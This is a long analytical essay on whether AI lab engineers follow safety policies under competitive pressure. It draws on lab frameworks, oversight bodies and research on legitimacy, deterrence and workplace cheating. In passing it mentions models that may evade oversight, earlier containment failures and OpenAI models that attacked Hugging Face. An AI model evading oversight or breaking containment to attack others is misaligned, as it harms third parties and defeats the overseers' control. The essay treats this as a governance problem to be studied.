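| Most dangerous capability level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Don't deploy while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant ones | Covers some, for the risk that they evade oversight |
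| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it thinks a model warrants it | OpenAI "may solicit" outside input |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |

The critics have a good case on halting development and on internal models. They overstate the contrast on outside testing, because the older framework also lets OpenAI decide when a model needs it. The new framework is stricter in that it counts much smaller disasters. It also covers harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

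Two similar tests may now have different legal force. If an engineer skips a test on a model that only her colleagues use, OpenAI may have broken its own promise without risking a fine, and her managers have less reason to check.

OpenAI's leaders also had considerable freedom under the stricter document. They had expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. According to Not For Private Gain, they still had not done so in September, when OpenAI gave Astra that designation. The company had restarted its largest training run four days earlier. It had paused some work and added protections for Astra, but the critics say it improvised those protections. Whether OpenAI broke the rule about halting development depends on whether protections chosen along the way count as "specified".

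### What staff can do about it

Leaders can't race without researchers, and good researchers are scarce. In the race model, a lab that cuts safety gains speed, but it loses capability if people leave in protest. If a lab lowers its safety, s, by 0.2 and the resulting resignations lower its capability, c, by 0.3, its score, c − s, falls by 0.1 and it ends up further behind. Leaders who expect this have a selfish reason to leave the safety policy alone, and if the threat of resignations is believable, nobody has to resign.

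Such threats have worked before. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. In that case, the staff defeated the people whose job was to oversee the chief executive. Employees can bargain for speed as well as safety, especially if they own shares.

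Employees' power also depends on how much the lab needs them to compete. Losing a safety researcher may not delay a launch at all. Not For Private Gain points to significant turnover among OpenAI's safety staff, and each departure could leave a workforce that objects less. The labs are also preparing for models that can do much of the research themselves. If such models arrive, the labs will need fewer people whose resignation would hurt them.

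On July 28, 2026, employees of several labs published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. It had 1,134 signatories that day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

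The letter shows widespread concern, but it is weak evidence that staff constrain their leaders, because some leaders signed it too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed on the first day. OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. The signatories also addressed their request to the government rather than their employers.

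If anything, the letter supports the view that competition decides. Employees and executives of rival companies wanted the option of slowing down and asked an outsider to help provide it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, although all would be better off if they cooperated. More conscientious staff at one lab would not solve that problem.

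In akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list, in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. The statement was fairly mild, so their anonymity could be a sign that they didn't feel powerful, though some may just value their privacy.

### Checks on leaders

The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit board that oversees OpenAI can require protections and stop a model's release. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security.

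The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and that its requests for information had delayed others. He said the company had not resisted. This is evidence that a committee can slow a lab during a race, although Not For Private Gain notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee did so.

The group also doubts that the committee can supervise the company closely. Its members work part-time, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff. As of September 2026, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. It is unclear whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

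Outside evaluators who work inside the labs could make leaders' decisions more visible. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto the reports. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Both labs' arrangements make it more likely that outsiders will learn about a waived rule, but they don't give evaluators the power to stop a release.

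The federal government has pushed for more outside checking. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so it is too early to say how demanding they will be.

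Auditors can also miss the problem if they only compare a lab's conduct with its policy, because a lab that has weakened the policy will pass. Anthropic plans a roughly annual outside review of this kind, which it says will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The board or an outside authority has to judge whether the policy itself is good enough.

### Shared thresholds

If competition makes labs cut safety, the most direct remedy is an agreement that binds all of them. In the race model, five teams that all kept s at 0.9 would face a 10% chance of disaster, compared with 80% or more at full enmity, and the most capable team would still win. Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements, as well as mergers and efforts to build trust. But any team could gain by secretly cutting safety, so someone would have to check that every team was complying.

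In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition drives progress but propose shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind competitors, and says that pausing its own training hurt its competitive position. It wants the first shared check to cover how well people can monitor a model. It would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to help judge when a model has reached a threshold.

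OpenAI has not said where the first threshold lies or what evidence would be enough to pass it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh on an opening proposal, but a threshold can't restrain anyone until the labs agree on where it is. OpenAI has also published its own perplexity scores to encourage a common measure. The race model suggests that doing this before there is an agreement is risky, since a leading lab that sees a rival close behind may cut safety to protect its lead.

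An agreement would also make the labs depend on one another's staff. Each company would need to trust test results from its rivals' engineers, and an engineer who tested a model half-heartedly could get a result below the threshold that should have stopped the model.

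## Whether legitimacy causes rule-following

Tyler's theory links fair treatment to legitimacy, and legitimacy to rule-following. Fairer procedures will improve compliance at a lab in the way he describes only if both links are causal. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, which show that the three tend to go together. Experiments support some parts of the theory much better than others.

### Problems with the surveys

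Typical surveys, like Tyler and Blader's study of bank staff, rely on employees' descriptions of themselves. This is a weakness because employees who want to look good can score higher on both legitimacy and rule-following.

Following a rule could also lead staff to see it as legitimate. An engineer who has spent years rerunning evaluations because a rule requires it may come to believe that the rule is worth the effort, partly because she would otherwise have to admit that she wasted a lot of time.

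A third possibility is that some people are conscientious by temperament, so they both respect authority and follow rules. Suppose half of a lab's 100 engineers are conscientious. Of these, 80% see the safety policy as legitimate and 90% rerun tests when they should. Of the others, 40% see it as legitimate and 60% rerun tests. Within each half, engineers who see the policy as legitimate rerun tests exactly as often as those who don't, so legitimacy has no effect in this invented lab.

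| View of the policy | Conscientious engineers | Other engineers | Number who rerun tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 40 | 20 | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Not legitimate | 10 | 30 | 27 of 40 (68%) |

A survey of the whole lab would still show a gap of about 12 percentage points. Researchers can adjust for traits they have measured, such as age and education, but they have rarely measured every relevant trait.

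The supervisor ratings in Tyler and Blader's national study prevent employees from overstating their own rule-following, but they can still reflect how conscientious an employee is. The ratings may also hide a different kind of reverse causation. Managers probably listen more patiently to employees who already follow the rules, which gives those employees good reason to call the company fair.

### Nagin and Telep against Tyler

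Researchers have argued for decades about whether legitimacy causes rule-following. Around 1990, James Gibson and Tyler disagreed about whether the US Supreme Court's fairness made people accept its unpopular rulings. Gibson doubted that ordinary citizens knew enough about the Court to judge how it treated people, and thought they inferred its fairness from their general respect for it. *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* found both sides' arguments persuasive but not conclusive.

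Nagin and the criminologist Cody Telep reopened the question for policing in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* (2017). They accepted that people who think the police are fair also tend to see them as legitimate and, with a few exceptions, to obey the law more. But they found that nobody had established that changing how officers treat people changes either perceived legitimacy or obedience.

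Tyler agreed that policing research on this point was scarce, but replied that large literatures in social psychology and management, including experiments, made the theory plausible enough to act on. He also thought it unrealistic to expect one encounter with an officer to greatly change views formed over a lifetime. Nagin and Telep welcomed the agreement about the evidence and said the main remaining dispute was how to describe that evidence to policymakers. They wanted to be blunt about its weaknesses.

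In an update, *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) raised a deeper objection to the theory than the lack of trials. If people's views of the police come from decades of history, culture, community and family, more polite officers may barely change them.

The case against a causal effect seems weaker inside a company. An engineer brings her general attitude to authority to work, but she hasn't dealt with her employer all her life, and she meets its managers every day. Nagin and Telep are also most sceptical about crimes such as robbery, which people think wrong whatever their opinion of the police. Few people have strong feelings about a rule that requires rerunning an evaluation after a small change to a model, so an engineer's opinion of whoever wrote it could matter more.

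Studies that follow the same people over time can show which belief comes first. *Reassessing the Relationship between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* (Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith, 2020) used seven rounds of interviews with 1,354 young offenders to test whether people who saw the police as fairer than they usually did in one interview saw them as more legitimate than usual in the next. This rarely happened. Most of the correlation usually found between perceived fairness and legitimacy came from lasting differences between people and from their own earlier views of police legitimacy.

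*The Process-Based Model of Policing Revisited* (2025) reports a similar result from three surveys of 617 people, most of them in high-crime parts of Baltimore. Seeing the police as fair did little to predict whether people later felt obliged to obey them. There was some sign of the reverse, that people who felt obliged to obey the police went on to rate them as fairer.

These results are a problem for the first link in Tyler's theory, but they don't test the second, from legitimacy to rule-following. The interviews were also held months apart, so they could have missed an effect that appears quickly and fades.

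### Training police officers to be fair

Randomised trials avoid most of these problems, because chance decides who gets the fairer treatment. *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest test at high-crime locations. The researchers chose 120 high-crime residential streets in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston, and randomly assigned half of them to officers trained in procedural justice. They paired 28 officers with similar backgrounds and randomly picked one from each pair for a 40-hour course on listening to people, being neutral, showing respect and demonstrating good motives. The other officers got half a day of training on policing high-crime streets.

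Observers who didn't know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts. The researchers also surveyed residents before and after the nine-month trial. In the table, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

| Outcome | Trained officers or their streets, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Fair conduct, as observers scored it | Better (effect size 0.39) |
| Disrespect towards the public | Less (0.51) |
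| Arrests | More than 60% fewer |
| Residents' view that police harass people | Less common (0.47) |
| Residents' view that police use too much force | Less common (0.34) |
| Residents' view that police are fair | No clear difference |
| Residents' view that police are legitimate | No clear difference |
| Recorded crime during the trial | 14% lower |
| Residents' calls reporting crime | 9% lower, but possibly chance |

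The course clearly changed how officers behaved, which is encouraging for a lab that wants to train its managers. Crime also fell, but residents apparently didn't come to see the police as more legitimate. Weisburd and colleagues therefore concluded that their results don't support the usual account, in which fairness works through legitimacy.

The fall in crime is less certain than the change in conduct. Recorded crime depends on officers writing reports, and officers who make fewer arrests may also write fewer reports. But the fall was larger than average in Cambridge, where there were few arrests to begin with. After the trial, recorded crime was 10% lower on the trained officers' streets, but this difference could be due to chance.

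The trial may also have missed a small gain in legitimacy. Trained officers did only about half to three-fifths of the policing on their streets, so residents still met untrained ones. About a third of the sampled households answered the surveys, but the rate fell to 17% in Houston when the pandemic forced the researchers to survey by telephone.

Other trials have used short scripts at traffic stops. In Queensland, drivers who heard a polite explanation of a breath test came away with a better opinion of the police. Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tested a similar approach in Scotland and found no improvement in legitimacy (*Enhancing Public Trust and Police Legitimacy during Road Traffic Encounters*, 2015). Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues pooled results from earlier police programmes in *Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* (2013) and found gains in satisfaction, cooperation and compliance,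 but not in legitimacy.

A trial in Seattle is closer to a workplace because it tested how supervisors treated police officers. In *Can You Build a Better Cop?* (2018), Emily Owens and colleagues report that supervisors met randomly chosen officers to discuss a recent, ordinary incident, and tried to listen and explain themselves respectfully. Those officers were then about 12% less likely to resolve an incident with an arrest, and they used force less often. But the meetings also made officers think about how they had handled the incident, and that reflection, rather than fair treatment, may have changed their behaviour. Making an arrest also isn't breaking a rule, so the drop in arrests doesn't show that officers followed rules more closely.

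### Letters to taxpayers

Tax authorities are a good source of evidence on threats and moral appeals because they can randomly vary the letters they send and see what people pay. In the mid-1990s, Minnesota warned a random group of taxpayers that it would examine their returns closely. Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian found that people on low and middle incomes then reported more income than a comparison group. People on high incomes reported less, possibly because they expected to negotiate with the auditor and wanted a low starting point. The same researchers found that letters about the services taxes fund, or about the honesty of most taxpayers, had little or no effect.

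In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Henrik Kleven and colleagues analysed a Danish experiment with about 40,000 taxpayers. The threat of an audit made people declare more income of the kinds they had to report themselves. It had no effect on income that employers and banks had already reported to the government, where there was almost no cheating to prevent. A lab could similarly expect audit warnings to matter little for tests that a computer logs automatically, and more for work that only the engineer sees, if the auditors can judge that work.

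Moral appeals sometimes work. *The Behavioralist as Tax Collector* (Hallsworth et al., 2017) reports an experiment in Britain that added sentences to reminders for people who were late paying tax. Telling people that nine out of ten paid on time, and that they were in a very small minority, raised the payment rate within about three weeks by around five percentage points. But these people had already declared what they owed, so the letters sped up payment but didn't uncover hidden income.

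Armenak Antinyan and Zareh Asatryan combined many such experiments in *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (2024). A plain reminder raised the share of people complying, which started at about a quarter, by 2.7 percentage points. Adding a moral message to the reminder raised it by another 1.4 points, while adding information about enforcement raised it by another 3.2. They warn that the effects are short-lived and that selective publication may have exaggerated them.

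These experiments show that a greater perceived risk of being caught changes behaviour. They are much weaker evidence against legitimacy, because a moral appeal is a poor substitute for it. A letter about schools and hospitals gives someone a reason to agree with paying, but it doesn't give her a say in the rules, make her treatment fairer or show that the tax authority has a right to her obedience. People also learn something new from the threat, whereas most already know that taxes pay for schools. And anyone who sees the tax authority as legitimate has probably paid, so the letter can only change the behaviour of people this kind of argument has already failed to persuade.

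The lab equivalent would be an email reminding engineers that evaluations protect the public. If the engineer still skipped her rerun after getting it, her managers would have learned very little about how she would have responded to being consulted about the rule.

### Information security policies

The closest research to AI labs is on ordinary companies' information security policies, which cover things like passwords, confidential data and internet use. Following these policies takes time, as evaluations do, and employees can often skip either unnoticed.

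In *Out of Fear or Desire?* (2011), Jai-Yeol Son compared deterrence and legitimacy in a survey of 602 American employees. Legitimacy and value congruence explained much more of the variation in compliance than sanctions did. Once he had included them, neither the certainty nor the severity of punishment had a statistically significant link with compliance. These results seem to favor legitimacy, but part of its link with compliance may come from the survey's wording, because asking whether a policy deserves obedience is close to asking whether someone obeys it. Adjusting for legitimacy would also hide some of enforcement's effect if visible enforcement makes a policy seem more legitimate.

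Later researchers have not consistently found the same thing. *Peers matter* (Yazdanmehra, Wang and Yang, 2020) describes conflicting results for both approaches, including a 2018 study that found no significant link between compliance and either legitimacy or value congruence. The paper's own survey suggests that colleagues are part of the explanation. Both approaches had weaker links with compliance where employees saw following rules as the norm, and among people easily influenced by their peers.

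Meta-analyses, which combine many studies, give a steadier picture. *Seeing the forest and the trees* (Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, 2017) pooled 25 studies. Larger numbers in the table mean a stronger link with compliance.

| Factor | Strength of link |
|---|---|
| Employee's attitude to complying | 0.57 |
| Personal norms and ethics | 0.54 |
| Belief that others expect compliance | 0.54 |
| Commitment of top management | 0.47 |
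| Certainty of detection | 0.41 |
| Expectation of punishment | 0.33 |
| Severity of punishment | 0.11 |
| Rewards | 0.05 |

Cram and colleagues did not include legitimacy among the 17 factors they compared. The most similar factor is personal ethics, which is closer to agreement or value congruence than to legitimacy. A factor's strong link with compliance also doesn't mean managers can change that factor, and Cram and colleagues point out that the strongest factors are probably the hardest for a company to influence.

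The low figure for severity may not be reliable. When the team expanded its analysis to 95 papers in 2019, certainty of detection and severity of punishment both had medium-sized links with compliance, between 0.30 and 0.50, according to *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*. Another 2019 meta-analysis, covering 35 studies and 10,547 responses, also linked compliance with certainty, severity and speed of punishment. Formal penalties predicted compliance no better or worse than informal ones, such as losing a manager's respect. Sanctions predicted behaviour better where the breach was malicious, such as misusing a company's systems. If that holds for labs, sanctions may work better against the theft of model weights than against hurried testing.

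None of this shows what causes compliance. The analysis of 35 studies counted only correlations and, by design, left out the effects of experimental changes. In Cram and colleagues' first analysis, 21 of the 25 studies measured what employees intended to do. The summary of earlier research lists 53 publications on deterrence and employee noncompliance from 2000 to 2022, 49 of which relied entirely on employees' self-reports.

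Przemysław Hensel and Agnieszka Kacprzak's study of employees' private internet use at work is one of the few to use company records. After the company punished some employees, both they and their unpunished colleagues cut back, and the change lasted for the three months the researchers could observe. The study had no comparison group, so something other than the punishment may have caused the drop.

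### Closer tests of fairness

Some experiments test the legitimacy account more directly because they vary how a rule is made or how managers explain a decision. In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman had players vote on whether to fine people who took advantage of a partner. A computer then randomly either followed the vote or made the choice itself. Players cooperated more under the fine when their vote had introduced it than when the computer had. The researchers compared people who had voted the same way, so the result wasn't just due to cooperative people choosing the fine. Still, when the fine wins the vote, players also learn that most of their group wants to cooperate, which is a reason to cooperate apart from any sense of obligation.

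Jerald Greenberg's *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990) found something similar in real workplaces. A manufacturer temporarily cut pay by 15% at two plants. Managers at one plant explained the reasons thoroughly and with evident regret, while managers at the other said little. Theft rose at both, but less where employees had heard the full explanation. Each kind of explanation was given at only one plant, so some other difference between the plants could account for the result.

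Neither experiment shows that the effect passed through a belief in legitimacy. In his doctoral thesis, Posch tried to test this using statistical methods that estimate how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief. He concluded that a felt duty to obey does affect compliance with the law, and that most of the causal evidence fits Tyler's theory. However, fair treatment seemed to work by giving people a sense of power, not the sense of belonging to a group that Tyler emphasises. These methods also assume that nothing else affects both the belief and the behaviour, so they too could give misleading results for the conscientious engineers in the example above.

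### Deterrence by the same standard

Surveys that link compliance to fear are no better as evidence than surveys that link it to respect. Barnes et al. (2024) followed 985 New Zealanders from age 18 to 38 and found that people form a sense early in life of how likely they are to be caught. This sense seems to be a general outlook covering many crimes, although people revise it when their circumstances change. An employee who says her company would catch her may therefore be describing her temperament as much as the company's audits. This problem applies to Tyler and Blader's finding on detection and to most of the information security research.

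Deterrence has better experimental support than legitimacy, at least on the chance of being caught. The tax letters varied that chance at random, and the call-centre company varied it without telling the staff who made the calls. The case for severe penalties has no comparable support.

| Claim | Best available evidence |
|---|---|
| A higher chance of being caught reduces rule-breaking | Field experiments, including one in a workplace |
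| Harsher penalties reduce rule-breaking | Mainly correlations, which vary a good deal |
| Training makes people in authority behave more fairly | A randomised trial with police officers |
| Fairer treatment makes an authority more legitimate | Strong correlations, but weak or mixed results from trials |
| People follow a rule more when they helped choose it | A laboratory experiment |
| Legitimacy makes employees follow rules they dislike | Correlations |

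Even a proven effect of legitimacy on rule-following could be small. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) compared results from many fields. Among interventions that change people's surroundings, legal and administrative sanctions had the least impact, programmes to make institutions more trustworthy had the second least, and making the desired behaviour easier had the most. For an engineer two days from a release, making compliance easier might mean an evaluation she can rerun overnight.

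A large lab could run its own test of the last claim in the table. It could let a random half of its teams help decide when a model needs retesting, give every team the same final rule, and have outsiders repeat a sample of evaluations from both halves. The most useful comparison would be among engineers who had argued for a looser rule. With 20 or 30 teams, though, the lab would detect only a large difference.

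## What holds when deadlines tighten or monitoring stops

Most research on rule-following looks at people on ordinary days, but the engineer with the missing rerun is two days from a release and probably tired and behind on other work. Some of the best records of how people follow rules in that state come from hospitals, where staff work long shifts and electronic badges can log whether they clean their hands. Hand-washing is like a required evaluation in that nearly everyone agrees with the rule, but following it takes time from the main job, and skipping it once usually has no visible result.

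### Hand-washing over a long shift

Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, tracked hand-washing by 4,157 caregivers at 35 hospitals across more than 13.7 million occasions when it was required. Compliance fell by an estimated 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift. A US health agency's summary of the same title (AHRQ PSNet, 2015) gives compliance as about 43% in the first hour and 35% in the last. The fall was steeper on busier shifts, and compliance recovered more after longer breaks between shifts.

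The caregivers knew the rule and knew the badges were recording them, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Taking a Break Could Mean Life or Death*. The hospital's penalties and its right to set rules presumably didn't change between morning and evening. Deterrence and legitimacy might therefore help explain why compliance started at only 43%, but they don't easily explain why it then fell. A tired nurse who walks past a dispenser probably isn't making a calculation, although the formula g < p × L + m could account for the fall if washing takes more effort late in the day, which would raise the gain from skipping it (g).

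Dai and colleagues think that demanding work uses up the mental resources people need to control their behaviour. When 23 laboratories later repeated a standard experiment on this theory, in 2016, they found almost no effect. The fall in hand-washing is better supported than the explanation. Steiny Wellsjo (2021), in *Simple Actions, Complex Habits*, also found a drop, of 5.9 points over a 12-hour shift, in separate data on 13,606 workers at 32 hospitals.

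Over a shift, compliance fell 43% less among workers who usually washed their hands than among those who usually didn't. Steiny Wellsjo attributes this to habit, which takes no attention. But the habits depended on familiar surroundings. Across all workers, compliance was 3 points lower when they covered a shift in another department and 1.4 points lower after a long absence. An engineer could form such habits for small daily actions, such as recording each change to a model, but she is unlikely to form one for a major evaluation that she runs a few times a year on a different model each time.

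A heavier workload may do little harm to compliance up to a point. *The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance* reports that, across 42,349 occasions for hand hygiene, compliance held steady until staff faced about 30 occasions an hour, then dropped. If AI labs are similar, a team with a little spare capacity may test nearly as carefully as one with a lot, but a team at its limit may do much worse.

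### When the badges come off

Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, studied how the badges themselves affected behaviour, using data on more than 5,200 caregivers in 71 units of 42 hospitals. The units introduced the badges at different times over three years, so the researchers could separate the effect of monitoring from general trends.

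UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that staff used the dispensers 28.4 times a day per bed just before monitoring and 46 times at its launch, while use by workers without badges didn't change. Use peaked in the 20th month. After three years it had fallen back to the first month's level, still well above the level before monitoring. Units that already washed more before monitoring also improved more under it. This doesn't fit well with the idea that surveillance mainly offends conscientious people, and it suggests that checks and good norms can work together while the checks last.

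Staats and colleagues reported that nine units later stopped monitoring individuals, and hand-washing there fell below its level before monitoring. UCLA Anderson Review reports 35 uses a day before monitoring and 28.4 after it ended. The second number matches the starting figure for all the units, so one of the two may be a mistake.

The researchers suspect that the badges had crowded out the caregivers' own reasons for washing. But Dai told Washington University in St. Louis that the team had no data on the psychology behind the drop (*What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*). The nine units also were not chosen at random. A unit whose managers had lost interest in hand hygiene might well have both dropped the badges and washed less. Staff could also have taken the end of monitoring as a sign that hand-washing no longer mattered much. On any of these explanations, a lab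 that audits its evaluations for a year and then stops could end up with worse testing than when it started.

Concern about a danger can also fade. *Hand hygiene after the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that compliance at one hospital fell from 90% to 83% and suggests that staff had become less worried about infection. Engineers who test carefully in the months after a frightening incident may likewise become less careful when the next year passes without another.

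### Missing a target by one word

A deadline also gives people a target they can narrowly miss. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) asked 154 students to play seven rounds of a word game, with one minute per round to make words from seven letters. They told some students to do their best, gave others a goal of nine words a round, and gave a third group the same goal but paid them $2 for each round in which they reached it. The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and reported whether they had made nine words.

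The students believed nobody could connect their claims to their work, but each person's last set of letters was unique, so the researchers could match the two without learning anyone's name.

| Instructions | Students who made a false claim at least once | False claims when one word short |
|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 10.5% of 57 | 15% of 27 rounds |
| Make nine words | 22.7% of 44 | 34% of 29 rounds |
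| Make nine words for $2 | 30.2% of 53 | 48% of 33 rounds |

The goal seems to have mattered even without money, and the difference between the paid and unpaid goals could be due to chance. Students with a goal who made both honest and false reports averaged 7.5 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5 in the rounds they reported honestly. Schweitzer and colleagues think a small lie is easier to justify and a near miss is more painful to admit. In the formula, m is smaller for a small breach.

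Most students never made a false claim, although they had no reason to fear being caught. Only one student took a dollar for a round without also claiming to have earned it. The deterrence formula without m can't account for that restraint. But ordinary honesty probably restrained the students, and the experiment doesn't show that they thought the researchers were entitled to obedience.

Capability thresholds create near misses of the same kind. Suppose a lab's policy requires stronger protections once a model solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and the final model solves 52%. An engineer could decide that two or three tasks were badly written and drop them. She might be right, but she probably wouldn't have looked for flaws if the score had been 40%. The lab can reduce this temptation by finalizing the list of tasks before the test. Schweitzer and colleagues advise managers to be especially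 watchful when employees are close to a goal or a deadline, so an auditor with limited time should probably check scores just below the threshold first.

### "A rival will ship anyway"

People who break a rule they broadly accept often have an excuse. Criminologists call this neutralization, because the excuse cancels the guilt they would otherwise feel. Siponen and Vance (2010), in *Neutralization*, applied the idea to information security. Respondents read about an employee who broke a security policy, for example by copying customer data to an unencrypted USB drive before a business trip. The respondents said how likely they would be to do the same, how far they accepted six kinds of excuse, and what punishment they would expect.

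The table adds an example of how each excuse could appear in a lab. A larger number means a stronger link between accepting the excuse and being willing to break the policy.

| Excuse | Survey example: breaking the policy is acceptable if... | What the engineer might tell herself | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | it gets a job done | "The whole team is counting on this launch." | 0.66 |
| Necessity | you are under a tight deadline | "A rival will ship anyway, so we can't wait." | 0.57 |
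| Past good conduct | your hard work makes up for it | "I ran every other test this year." | 0.55 |
| No harm | nobody gets hurt | "The old result was fine." | 0.53 |
| Bad rule | complying takes too much time | "Whoever wrote this has never released a model." | 0.45 |
| No responsibility | you aren't sure what the policy is | "Nobody told me what counts as a significant change." | 0.34 |

Expecting formal penalties was more weakly linked to willingness to break the policy, at −0.28. The comparison somewhat overstates the importance of excuses, because someone who says she would break a policy will naturally agree that breaking it can be acceptable, so the two answers partly measure the same thing.

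*The Nexus Between Sanctions and Neutralization in Information Security* (2025) surveyed 246 British employees to test whether excuses make threats less effective. It found that sanctions had less influence on people who accepted excuses, and that strict sanctions could counteract this. *Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations* (Vance, Siponen and Straub, 2020) notes that several earlier studies had also suggested excuses as a possible reason deterrence fails.

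In the running example, an expected loss of $20,000 and a sense of obligation worth $40,000 together outweighed the $50,000 the engineer would gain by skipping the rerun. If she tells herself that a rival will ship anyway and her sense of obligation falls by half, the total drops to $40,000 and she skips the rerun.

Even a very severe penalty may not remove every excuse for breaking a rule. In *High-Risk Deviant Decisions*, Trinkle, Warkentin and colleagues (2021) asked future auditors about altering their working papers to hide a security problem, an act that could end their careers. The threat of losing their careers made them less willing to do it, but blaming pressure from a supervisor still worked as an excuse.

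The excuse about rivals is especially convenient in a lab because leaders publicly use a version of it to explain why their company won't hold back alone. An engineer can then repeat an argument she has heard from people she respects. The argument may be sound when the company is deciding its policy, but it is a poor reason for her to skip a test, since the policy leaves that decision to others.

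Staff also find it easier to excuse violations under strain. King and Paul's *Neutralization Tendencies in Information Systems Security Violations* describes research in which stress from security requirements left employees frustrated and tired, and the same person accepted excuses more readily at some times than at others. In another study, training against such excuses reduced their use but didn't end it. A lab could at least run this training well before a launch and cover the excuses staff are likely to make.

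### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, punished thousands of employees for cheating that its own targets encouraged. In September 2016, regulators announced penalties of $185 million because employees had opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission. Over about five years, the bank had dismissed some 5,300 people for improper sales practices, or roughly 1% a year of the around 100,000 people in its branch division.

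The bank's independent directors published an investigation in April 2017. They blamed sales goals that many employees couldn't reach honestly and managers who relentlessly pressed staff to meet them. Employees who had cheated cited that pressure more often than the lure of a bonus. The bank dropped its branch sales goals only in October 2016, after the fine.

The deterrence formula shows why the dismissals achieved so little. Suppose a banker thinks she has a 30% chance of losing her job if she misses her target and a 5% chance of losing it if she opens false accounts. If the job is worth $40,000 to her, missing the target costs her $12,000 on average and cheating costs $2,000. She will cheat unless her sense of obligation is worth more than $10,000 to her. A harsher form of dismissal wouldn't help, because she could lose the same job whether she cheats or misses the target.

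The sales targets, which set the workload, therefore seem to explain most of the cheating at Wells Fargo. Penalties mattered too, but staff were more likely to be punished for missing targets honestly than for cheating. Legitimacy explains less. The bank's ethics rules forbade the conduct, and staff had little reason to doubt its right to forbid it, but the managers they answered to every day wanted sales. Many employees never cheated, as far as anyone knows, so personal values must have made some difference. Nobody knows how much worse the cheating would have been without the dismissals.

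Schweitzer and colleagues mention an earlier case at Sears, an American retailer that set difficult goals for its car-repair advisers in the early 1990s. California regulators found that its repair shops had done unnecessary work 90% of the time, and the chairman admitted that the goal-setting process had contributed. A lab would repeat the pattern if it dismissed engineers for skipping reruns but kept a launch schedule that left no time to do them.

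### Boeing

Boeing's engineers are a closer match to lab staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of them to check and approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf, while Boeing still pays them. An engineer who tests an AI model for the company that wants to release it is in much the same position.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The House of Representatives' transportation committee investigated, and its 2020 report describes a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived potential undue pressure. The committee linked the pressure on the MAX programme to competition with Airbus, and recorded that managers had kept a clock in a conference room counting down to programme deadlines. In 2021, the FAA reported that about a third of a small sample of authorised employees still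 described pressure or similar obstacles. In 2024, an expert panel found that Boeing had reorganised the unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still affect these employees' pay and furlough ranking.

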